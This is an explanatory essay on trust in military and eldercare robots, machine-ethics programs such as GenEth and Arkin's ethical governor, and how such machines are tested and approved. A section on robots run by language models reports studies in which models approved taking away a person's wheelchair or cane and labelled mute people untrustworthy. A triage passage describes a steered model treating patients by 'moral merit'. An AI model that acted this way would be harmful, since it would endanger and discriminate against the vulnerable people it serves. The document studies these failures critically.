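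The polling firm Public First questioned over 10,000 adults in Germany, Britain, France, the United States and Canada for the news outlet Politico on 6–9 February, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zachód obawia się III wojny światowej. Wyniki międzynarodowego sondażu niepokoją*. *Politico*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that 33% of Germans would let AI systems make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, even if this made the decisions less transparent. Another 47% wanted humans to decide, compared with 57% in Britain. Kommersant puts support for AI decisions in the other four countries at 26%, but torre.news' *One in three Germans in favor of AI-controlled killer bots* (2026) says it was no higher than 22%.

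A small change in a question's wording can affect poll results more than the country where it is asked. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an American advocacy group commissioned, covered 2,200 US adults on 6–8 March. Of these, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". But when the pollsters asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to kill in war without a person making the final decision, only 57% said no and 29% said yes. At least 4% must have said yes to both questions. Those answers may be consistent, since someone can want human judgement as a rule and still make an exception for shooting down missiles. The 18-point gap between 75% and 57% is nearly twice the gap between Germany and Britain in the Politico poll.

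Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point of this belief, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses together. Readiness to use military force came next, at 0.17. Moral opposition to machines that kill was almost unrelated to support for the six uses together, but it was linked to lower ratings for the automatic weapon. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support.

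People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and fear that rival states will have it. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That habit would also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, when the researchers had expected them to be less so. The researchers could test this by reversing the wording of half the statements.

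Governments may not follow these opinions. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, although the British public was the most cautious in both international polls.

### Soldiers and officers

Soldiers have more at stake than the public, because they may have to fight beside these weapons. In a 2021 study, Jai Galliott and colleagues surveyed trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Many did not want to deploy alongside robots that could decide to kill without supervision. The trainees had little or no experience of such robots, so they were responding to the idea of them.

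Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. An officer may consider a weapon unreliable but still think her army needs it if the enemy has one. She might then support buying it but refuse to rely on it near her own troops. A poll that measured only support would not record her distrust.

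### The same act by a person and a machine

In judgement studies, researchers describe an act, tell some people that a human did it and others that a machine did, and compare the ratings. The outcome is the same in both stories, so it cannot explain any difference in the ratings.

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight such experiments with 5,837 people in total. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man called Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will most likely never wake up, then either turns off his life support or keeps it on. Participants rated statements such as "It is morally wrong to carry out such a decision" from 1 to 7.

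People approved less of a robot turning off life support than of a human doing so. The researchers call this the asymmetry effect. It appeared among both English and Czech speakers, whether the AI made the final decision or only recommended it to a human.

The asymmetry disappeared in two situations. People approved about equally of human and robot doctors who kept life support on. They also judged the two alike when a conscious patient asked to die and the doctor gave a lethal injection or removed the respirator. A general dislike of machines that make medical decisions would have lowered the robot's ratings in these cases too. People seem to object less when the machine keeps the patient alive or follows the patient's wishes.

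Laakasuo and colleagues found two partial causes. People thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain its decision. Telling people that the doctor was competent or could explain itself raised approval. A family might reasonably want an explanation before anyone turns off a ventilator, and a robot that could only display a probability would explain little.

However, the effect is small. In the first experiment, the combination of who decided and what they decided explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, but none held up consistently, so they call the work exploratory. The participants also weren't typical of patients' families. The average age in the first experiment was 40, and the team recruited some of the Czech speakers through science-fiction groups.

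In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues studied a dilemma in which a drone pilot or an AI has orders to launch a missile at a terrorist compound, but the strike may kill a child. Calling it off protects the child but risks a terrorist attack. Most participants favoured launching, whether the decision fell to the pilot or the AI. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, participants blamed the pilot more for disobeying the order than for obeying it, but blamed the AI equally for either choice. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying.

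Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains this. People see a pilot as a member of an organisation, so an order helps excuse the pilot who fires and counts against the pilot who refuses. They don't see a machine as part of the organisation in the same way, so the order makes less difference to how they judge it. If that is right, describing the AI as a long-serving member of the unit with a rank and a commander should make people judge it more like the pilot.

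Some experiments suggest that people prefer machines to hold back, but not all do. In an earlier experiment by Laakasuo's group, people accepted a human nurse who forced medicine on a patient as readily as one who respected his refusal, but they tolerated a robot nurse only if it respected the refusal. In another of Malle's experiments, where an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, people thought it more wrong for a machine to do nothing than to act. Laakasuo and colleagues say that no existing theory predicts when people will judge machines differently from humans.

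These ratings measure blame and approval, not trust. Someone may blame a pilot for a decision and still trust her to fly, or approve of a robot's decision without ever wanting to deal with the robot.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure trust directly. One common scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has twelve statements that people rate from 1 to 7. They include "I am wary of the system", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". The last statement means a resident could score higher just because the robot has been in the day room for a year.

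*Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) reviews studies from 2013 to 2024 of older adults' trust in these robots. Most were laboratory studies that relied on self-reports, and many involved healthy people without age-related disabilities. Researchers had no standard measure of trust, so the same score may mean different things in different studies. Gul and colleagues propose combining self-reports with objective measures.

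A single trust score can also obscure different kinds of trust. Gul and colleagues distinguish trust in a robot's performance from acceptance of it as a social partner. Zhong and Schmiedel's residents wanted both, expecting the robot to find the right room and also to act in their interests and keep their secrets. A resident who rates the robot high for manners and low for navigation could have the same average score as someone who rates it the opposite way, though only the first would be careful about following it.

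People who have never used a robot have to imagine one before they can rate it. One person may picture a robot vacuum cleaner and another a machine from a film. Jungherr and colleagues let people say they could not assess a military use. Their main analysis then filled in these missing answers with a standard statistical method, which gave opinions to people who had said they had none.

Even an honest trust rating from an experienced user cannot show whether her trust is warranted. Suppose two residents both give their fall detectors 6 out of 7, but one detector catches 95% of falls and the other catches 60%. The residents' trust is the same, so at most one of them is well calibrated. It would be more useful to ask each resident how many of the next 100 falls her detector would catch, then compare her answer with test results. If she says 95 and the true figure is 60, she overtrusts it by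 35 percentage points. Kristin Schaefer's scale for trust in robots comes closer to this, since people use it to estimate what percentage of the time a robot will do various things.

### Why people defer to machines they say should not decide

In polls, most people who give an opinion want humans to make lethal decisions. Yet in Holbrook's experiments, most people changed their decision about whether to kill when a robot disagreed with them, even though its answers were random. They may not have seen a conflict with the view in the polls. The polls were about machines that decide alone, whereas Holbrook's robot told participants that the decision was theirs, so they could follow it every time and still believe that a human was in charge.

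Researchers could test this by asking people ARI's question a few weeks before they play the drone game. If opponents of autonomous weapons follow the robot as often as supporters do, their opposition does not make them less prone to automation bias.

Self-confidence may also explain the gap, because identifying blurred pictures in the game gives people a reason to doubt their own judgement that they don't have when answering a poll. If this is the cause, people should defer to the robot less when the pictures are clearer, or when the experimenter tells them they have been right more often than it has.

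Or people may defer to the robot because they want to share the blame. An experimenter could tell half the participants that they will have to justify their decision to a panel afterwards. This might make them more careful, but it might also make them follow the robot more often, because they could use its advice as an excuse. The experimenter should therefore tell some of them that the panel will not accept that excuse.

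Some of the deference may be an effect of the laboratory setting. Gul and colleagues mention a study in which people followed a robot partly because they were keen to take part in an experiment and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. A care home could test whether staff also defer to robots when no researcher is present. Staff would agree in advance to occasional unannounced tests in which a robot makes a harmless mistake, such as announcing the wrong room for a singing class. If staff correct the robot more often than people in laboratories do, the experiments have exaggerated the problem.

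People may also accept a robot they had said they would refuse because they have no alternative. A care home could ask new residents whether they would let a robot lift them, and record what they do six months later. Many who had said no might by then accept it, either because it was gentler than they expected or because they had learned that nobody else comes at night. The home can distinguish these reasons only if it also records whether it offered them a human carer.

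## Robots programmed to weigh human welfare

Since the mid-2000s, a few researchers have tried to write programs that weigh human welfare, so that a robot could balance an elderly resident's safety against her freedom, or hold its fire when an attack would break the laws of war. A fall detector, by contrast, calls for help when the chance of a fall passes a threshold someone chose, whether or not the resident wants to be left alone.

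### Turning duties into numbers

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began with a dilemma familiar to nurses. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help him, should the nurse try again to change his mind or accept his decision? In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) approached this through prima facie duties, which bind a person unless a weightier duty overrides them. For example, people should keep their promises, but they may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Philosophers who defend this view had not given a general method for deciding which duty takes priority. The Andersons hoped that a program could learn one from cases.

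Their method has four steps:

1. An ethicist lists what matters in one type of decision. For medicine reminders, the list is harm, benefit and respect for the patient's autonomy.
2. Each possible action gets a score on each duty, positive if it fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. Scores for preventing harm and respecting autonomy run from −1 to +1, and scores for doing good run from −2 to +2.
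3. The program receives cases in which ethicists agree on the better of two actions. It subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and searches for a rule that gives the agreed answer every time.
4. In a new situation, the robot scores its options and applies the rule.

The 2007 version dealt with only 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program four of them, and the rule it found also gave the right answer in the other 14. They took the right answers from a book by two bioethicists, assuming that others in the field would agree.

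Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that does this for any type of dilemma, using the example of a car that can take control from its driver. GenEth starts with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other. In one case, a driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist judges that the car should not take control. Not taking control scores two points higher on the driver's autonomy and the same on everything else, so GenEth raises the rule's minimum score for autonomy until taking control no longer counts as preferable too.

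Then the ethicist adds a case in which a driver weaves in and out of his lane for no visible reason. This time the car should take over, which is two points better for lane-keeping but two points worse for autonomy. The existing rule would exclude that action, so GenEth adds another clause. An action is now preferable if it is better for lane-keeping, or if it is at most one point worse on both lane-keeping and autonomy. If the ethicist enters two cases with identical scores but opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a duty or use a finer scale.

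For medicine reminders, GenEth produced a rule that Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, publish in full. The robot should notify an overseer, such as a nurse or doctor, if any of these is true of notifying compared with staying quiet:

- It is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
- It is at least 3 points better at doing good.
- It is at most 1 point worse on harm, at most 3 points worse on benefit and at most 1 point worse on autonomy.

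### A refused tablet, hour by hour

The Andersons imagine their eldercare robot, EthEl, at work in a care home. A resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his tablet later. It accepts this and continues its rounds, because little is at stake yet. When he will soon be in pain without the tablet, the robot returns and reminds him again. He ignores it, so it goes to find a nurse.

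Anderson and Anderson (2010) explain in *Robot Be Good* that the scores come from information the overseer enters: the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur, and the most good the dose could do and how long until that good is lost. The scores then change as time passes.

Suppose a resident refuses a tablet at eight in the morning and refuses again when the robot reminds her at ten. Her doctor has entered a maximum benefit of 2, which she loses over four hours, and a maximum harm of 1, which takes six hours to develop. Suppose too that the lost benefit and the harm both grow at a steady rate, and that the program rounds them down to whole numbers. Each set of three numbers below gives the scores for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

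| Time | Notify | Stay quiet | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Wait |
| 10:00 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Wait |
| 12:00 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +4, −2 | Notify |
| 14:00 | +1, +2, −1 | −1, −2, +1 | +2, +4, −2 | Notify |

At eight and ten, notifying the overseer meets none of the conditions, because it lowers her autonomy by two points and gains too little. At noon, the gain in benefit reaches 4, above the required 3, so the robot notifies the overseer. If the tablet only prevented harm, the robot would wait until two.

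The result depends heavily on numbers that have nothing to do with ethics. If the doctor had entered twelve hours instead of four for the loss of benefit, the robot would have waited until two o'clock. If the program had rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, it would have sent its notification at eleven.

The resident's reasons for refusing make no difference. A woman who refuses because the tablet makes her dizzy gets the same treatment as one who has forgotten what it is for. Under the 2007 rule, health workers were to challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision was not fully autonomous, perhaps because she did not understand the consequences. The robot's version assumes that she is a competent adult, and the robot still overrides her wish for privacy once enough is at stake. This is less serious than it sounds, because the robot only sends a message, and a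 nurse can then ask her why she refused.

### Where ethicists agree

To test GenEth's rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice dilemmas about medicine reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and on each dilemma a majority agreed with it.

But 60% of the questions were cases that the program had learned from. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The Andersons think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. They may be right, but nobody in a real care home would point out those features to the robot.

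The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists lack a consensus. This limit is sensible but hard to apply here, because the Andersons had earlier treated refusing a tablet and refusing a treatment as the same kind of dilemma and used one rule for both. Other researchers in machine ethics object that the method relies on moral intuitions and treats autonomy inadequately.

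The Andersons first put a rule of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to her and e-mail the overseer. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later ran the method on a simulated and a real eldercare robot. By then, the Andersons' plans for Nao included charging its battery, looking for tasks, keeping a resident company and warning her if she refused medicine. They scored a warning as one degree against her autonomy and a call to an overseer as two.

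### A check before an armed robot fires

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a safeguard for armed robots called an "ethical governor," which examines an attack that other software has proposed and either allows or blocks it. The Andersons' rule, by contrast, ranks a robot's options and picks the best, so it can prompt the robot to help someone.

The governor holds a list of constraints drawn from the laws of war and an army's own rules of engagement. It compares each proposed attack with these constraints before the weapon fires (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*). If the attack would break one, the governor blocks it, tells the operator which constraint it might have broken, and notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. For example, if a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral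 in a cemetery and its constraints forbade attacks there, the governor would block the strike, and the planner might propose following the fighters until they had left.

Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that the design would also send a message to military lawyers for review after the action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Such a record might have helped investigators of some past accidents work out why a crew fired. Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department would use his design, and said that researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in a project.

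The main objection is that the governor can only check the output of the robot's sensors and recognition software. Noel Sharkey, who also wrote on the ethics of robot care, has long argued that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. If the software labels a farmer with a spade as a fighter with a rifle, the attack breaks no constraint, so the governor allows it and the record shows it as lawful. Surrender is even harder to recognise, because a man may raise a white cloth, drop his weapon, or be too badly wounded to do either.

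Arkin replies that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also make these mistakes, often when they are frightened or angry. He doesn't expect a robot to behave perfectly in battle, but he thinks it could do better than soldiers do. Routledge, which published his book on the subject, describes the first steps towards such robots as within reach. Arkin also notes that soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence. A robot doesn't need that plea because it can wait, move closer and risk destruction to find out who is in front of it. He concedes that nobody can guarantee that an army would program its robots to put civilians' safety above their own.

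This reply works well when the robot risks only itself. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 believed they were under attack, and a machine with nobody inside could have held its fire. But air-defence systems usually protect people nearby, and waiting puts them in danger too. Waiting also helps only if a closer look makes recognition more reliable, which depends on the sensors. A later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes a way to assess whether a weapon is legally and ethically ready for use, in order to reduce harm to civilians. This shifts the argument from the governor's logic to evidence about the whole weapon, and the objection should be judged on that evidence.

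Arkin also intended the design for use outside war, and told Robohub that his group had developed an "intervening" version for health care. The same difficulty would arise in a care robot. Its governor could stop it from lifting someone who is in pain, but would first have to detect a grimace on a face stiffened by Parkinson's disease.

### Triage where experts disagree

The Andersons want to keep machines out of decisions on which experts disagree. In 2022 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment to study such decisions. Its main example is battlefield triage, in which a medic with too many casualties must choose whom to treat first. Two good medics may choose differently, so nobody can score an algorithm against a single correct answer.

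Researchers in the programme instead test whether an algorithm decides as a trusted person would. They identify attributes that distinguish one decision-maker from another, such as willingness to take risks, and adjust the algorithm to match a particular profile. DARPA planned to show triage professionals a set of decisions without saying whether they came from a person, an adjusted algorithm or an ordinary one. The professionals would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

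*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a 2024 paper, tested an early step of this with written scenarios and multiple-choice answers. In one scenario, six wounded people arrive at a field hospital after an unexpected attack. The medic can treat three and has to leave the other three to an inexperienced soldier. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) compared small models from the Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families, with and without instructions to favour a high or low level of an attribute. The six attributes were:

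- following protocol
- fairness
- avoiding risk
- continuing to care for current patients
- moral desert, meaning what people deserve
- utilitarianism, meaning the greatest total good

These tests score a model on alignment accuracy, which is how well its choices match the requested profile. A model asked for low fairness therefore scores well by choosing the less fair answer. High accuracy shows that people can steer the model, but it does not show that the model treats the right casualty.

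*ALIGN* (2025), a paper about software for comparing such models, gives an example. A thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The ordinary model treats the thief first because of his injuries. The model instructed to value moral desert treats the other person first, on the grounds that he has more "moral merit". Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers, even though many people would sympathise with the second model's choice. A model that faithfully copied a medic's strong views about who deserves help could therefore break the law, and do so faster than the medic.

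The wording of the instructions matters too. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tried another method on the same attributes, with a written description for each high and low level. Its description of high fairness emphasises impartiality, while the one for low fairness mentions priorities that reflect the "unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine. Because that sounds reasonable, a medic who chose a profile from such descriptions might not realise he had selected low fairness.

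So far, these results show that instructions can change which answer a model picks, but not that medics would delegate to it or that more casualties would survive. DARPA's blinded comparison is meant to test whether medics would delegate. The written scenarios also supply facts that a medic would have to find out, such as how badly each person is bleeding. The wounded have no say in whose profile the algorithm copies.

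### A simulated strike on a city's air defences

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated how a planner and an AI might assess proportionality together. In their imaginary operation, a computer attack disables a coastal city's air defences for an hour so that aircraft can get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping.

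Their model tracks the planner's expertise, trust and mental workload, the AI's competence and authority, and how far the two share the same picture of the situation. Equations describe how each quantity changes. For example, the AI's authority grows or shrinks at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared picture − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, the shared picture is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35, so the AI's authority changes at a rate of +0.18. Maathuis and Cools state that authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes. But if trust and the shared picture stay at their starting values, even an uncertainty of 1 would leave the rate at +0.0175, and authority would still rise. Under this equation, the AI would start to lose authority only after trust or the shared picture had worsened.

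In the simulation, the planner and the AI learn from each other for about half an hour. Then trust collapses and the AI quickly loses its authority. The proportionality score is positive for only 44% of the hour, or about 26 minutes, so Maathuis and Cools conclude that the commander should delay, cancel or re-plan the strike.

The paper overstates its results when it claims they prove the model effective. No planner or AI took part in the simulation, the numbers describe one hypothetical strike, and the paper reports no comparison with real attacks or with the judgement of military lawyers. The model also makes the military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, which is odd because disabling the air defences should be worth the same to the pilots whoever planned the strike. The simulation may help planners see how their assumptions interact, but it did not test whether a person and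 an AI can assess proportionality well.

### Robots run by language models

When a robot uses a language model to turn spoken requests into actions, its behaviour depends on patterns the model learned from text, rather than on a list of duties that an inspector could read. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues examined what such models would have a robot do. The models came from families including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Llama and Mistral.

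One group of tests checked for discrimination in models' decisions about how close a robot should come to different people, what facial expression it should show them, and how it should treat them in rescue and home assistance. Some models labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, untrustworthy, which could affect how a robot treats a resident who has lost her speech after a stroke.

Another group asked models whether harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. The models approved a command to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. People who depend on these aids have compared losing one to having a leg broken. An 80-year-old without her walking frame may be unable to reach the toilet or the telephone, or may fall while trying.

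A ban on touching mobility aids would not solve the problem. A woman who has gone to bed may want the robot to move her walking frame out of the way and bring it back in the morning. If a nephew gave the same command to keep her in her room, it would be abuse. The robot would need information about who was asking, whether she had agreed and when she would next need to stand. A governor like Arkin's could check these conditions before the robot moved, but again only if it had that information.

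Hundt and colleagues tested what language models would have robots do, but no robot actually carried out a command such as taking someone's wheelchair. The models are now at least two years old. Newer ones may refuse such commands more often, or may refuse the obvious ones but accept the same requests when they are worded more politely. Repeating the tests on 2026 models would show which. Hundt and colleagues also cite an earlier study of a robotics algorithm that identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. This would undermine an explicit rule as much as a language model, because a rule that protects people cannot protect someone the software doesn't recognise as a person.

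### What a working prototype proves

Nao offered a patient her medicine and e-mailed the overseer, which showed that a robot can compute an ethical rule and act on the result. This mattered because some philosophers had doubted that anyone could compute ethics at all. The demonstration did not establish that the doctor had entered the right number of hours, or that the robot could distinguish a refusal from other sounds, such as a cough.

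Suppose the woman who says no at eight o'clock and again at ten has already swallowed a tablet from a packet in her handbag. At noon the robot correctly calculates that the benefit is gone and reports that she has refused her medicine. A nurse who trusts the report may persuade her to take a second dose. The robot could justify its message by citing the clause of the rule it used and the cases behind that clause, but the nurse would still have to check the handbag to find out whether the woman had already taken her medicine.

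## Testing and approving a robot before people depend on it

A care home will eventually stop checking every dose from its medicine dispenser, because nurses cannot check everything every day. Before then, it should find out how often the machine gets a dose wrong.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a dispenser gives out n doses in a test without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the doses are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how large p could be before this chance drops below 5%. The answer is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to e⁻³, or 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that the dispenser makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 doses, they therefore need about 3,000 clean doses. (The 59 falls that a detector had to catch in a row, to show that it misses fewer than 5%, come from the same rule.)

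A home where 50 residents each take four doses a day gives out 200 doses daily, so it would finish this test in 15 days. But one mistake in 1,000 isn't very good, because the same home would see a wrong dose about every five days. To show that the home would see less than one mistake a year, testers would need 219,000 doses without a mistake, which would take three years. Thirty such homes could complete that test together in about five weeks.

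A single mistake doesn't end the test, but it makes it longer.

| Mistakes seen in n doses | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Doses needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The testers have to fix the number of doses in advance and report every attempt. A maker whose dispenser fails once in 1,000 doses on average has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-dose test by luck. If the maker repeats the test 14 times without changing the dispenser, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once.

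The rule also assumes that mistakes are independent, but real faults tend to cluster. A dispenser may work correctly until the clocks go back in October, then release everybody's tablets at the wrong hour. A 15-day test in June would miss this fault, however many doses it included.

No army will fire 3,000 missiles to test one weapon. Engineers can instead test its recognition software on thousands of recorded pictures and test the rest of the weapon cheaply in simulation. But a simulation includes only the kinds of problems its programmers thought of.

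### Rare falls and rare tanks

A thorough test can still mislead a buyer if tanks or falls are far more common in the test than where the machine will work. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and 10 are military. A classifier that is right 99% of the time about each kind flags about 10 military vehicles and about 10 of the 990 civilian ones, so about half the vehicles it flags are civilian. If its maker had tested it on 500 of each, 99% of the flagged vehicles would have been military. As with Patriot's missile labels, the difference comes from the base rate, the share of real targets among everything in the sensor's view.

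In an earlier example, an operator needed to be 98% sure before firing. For 98% of flagged vehicles on this road to be military, the classifier could wrongly flag at most one in every 4,900 civilian vehicles. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to show it about 14,700 civilian vehicles without it wrongly flagging any.

The same arithmetic applies to a fall monitor. Suppose there are 10 falls in 10,000 hours of monitoring, and the monitor catches 90% of them but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. Staff would get 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of alarms would mean a fall. A home that monitored 40 residents around the clock would have nearly 10 false alarms a day.

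Adding a second, independent sensor that is equally good, and sounding the alarm only when both agree, would raise the share of alarms that are real falls from 8% to 89%. But the system would then catch 81% of falls instead of 90%. A home might do better to have the first sensor send the robot to look, and call a nurse only if the robot finds someone on the floor or gets no answer.

### When old results stop counting

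A test result applies only to the version of the machine that was tested and the kind of place it was tested in. A fall monitor that worked well in rooms with one resident may work badly when a couple shares a room, because the sensor can detect the person standing and miss the one on the floor.

Software updates limit how much evidence a home can gather about the dispenser's reliability. If the maker updates the dispenser every month, each version gives out about 6,000 doses in the home with 50 residents before the next one replaces it. Even if all of those doses are correct, the home can show only that the version fails less than once in 2,000 doses. It can carry over results from earlier versions only if the update cannot have affected how the machine chooses a pouch. Otherwise, the maker has to pool results from many homes or run a large test before each release.

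The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires new tests after a change to a weapon's software, to make sure the change has not weakened its safety features. Pentagon software rules that took effect in September 2026 treat code written by AI as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

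An enemy can also make earlier test results useless without changing the software. Suppose a classifier misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000, always because of an unusual paint pattern. An enemy who finds the pattern can paint it on every tank, and the classifier will then misidentify them all. In a care home, hardly anyone tries to fool the dispenser. The first version of the US directive, which FAS summarises, listed jamming, decoys, false signals and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake. According to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, one possible explanation is that Russian jamming confused its autonomous systems.

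Armies therefore have reason to test such weapons again as the enemy changes, but they also want new equipment quickly. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approval of weapons against drones. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the department's announcement, carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This avoids duplicate reviews when two services buy the same jammer. It is less clear whether a new enemy tactic counts as a material change, since the equipment and its use stay the same. Approvers may also give temporary permission when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. A short test with no failures is weak evidence of that, because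 a system that fails one time in ten could still complete thirty runs without a failure.

### Standards and EU law for care robots

Approval usually means that someone has checked a machine against a written list of requirements. For care robots, the main list is ISO 13482, an international safety standard from 2014. It covers robots that fetch things, carry people or help them move, but not medical devices or military robots. The maker must identify hazards, such as a robot tipping over, pressing too hard or making a wrong decision by itself. The maker must then remove these hazards by design where it can, add protective devices where it can't, and warn users about any remaining risks. The standard is voluntary, but following it helps a maker show that its robot meets European safety law.

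A robot can pass safety tests and still be of little use. The Hobbit robot, for example, could have passed every test for sharp edges and still spent minutes trying and failing to pick up a glasses case. In 2025 the International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 63310, which addresses this problem by setting performance criteria for robots that help old people in a connected home. Families still have reason to ask for the test results, because a certificate for the whole robot may not show how many falls the robot fails to detect.

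Several European laws will soon ask more of makers.

| EU law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Makers pay for harm from defective software as well as defective hardware | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | An outside body must assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving software | 20 January 2027 |
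| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Risk management, logs and human oversight, for example for software that reads emotions | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | The same duties for AI that serves as a safety component, for example in many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the AI Act's dates. Until the new dates arrive, a companion robot that claims to recognise sadness can be sold in Europe without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though other safety and privacy laws apply to it.

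The Act will also require makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias, which it explicitly mentions. A warning in the manual might satisfy a careless inspector, but the laboratory experiments suggest that it would do little to reduce that bias on a night shift.

The scope of the term "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation isn't obvious. It clearly covers a robot that keeps learning in a resident's home, but it may not cover a fall detector that learned in the factory and no longer changes. Whether the detector is covered determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine it.

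### How the United States reviews a weapon

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own rules.

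Lawyers cannot do such a review without test results. They may conclude that a drone that recognises armoured vehicles is lawful to use in a desert, but only if engineers can tell them how often it mistakes a tractor for one. Under Hegseth's memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. That may be enough time to read a sound test report, but not to discover that a report is unreliable.

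The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, sets additional guidelines for autonomous weapons, meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment unless it is exempt (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). Some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are exempt, so air defences, the systems with the best-documented accidents, can be developed and deployed without this review.

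Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive, which is often mistaken for a ban, does not prohibit any particular weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive most of the review if the military need is urgent. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had had to go through the review, and Breaking Defense inferred that either no weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. In August 2023 an official said that reviews had started but would not name the weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to the waivers and to the directive's ambiguous key terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review is strict without knowing which weapons officials reviewed or rejected.

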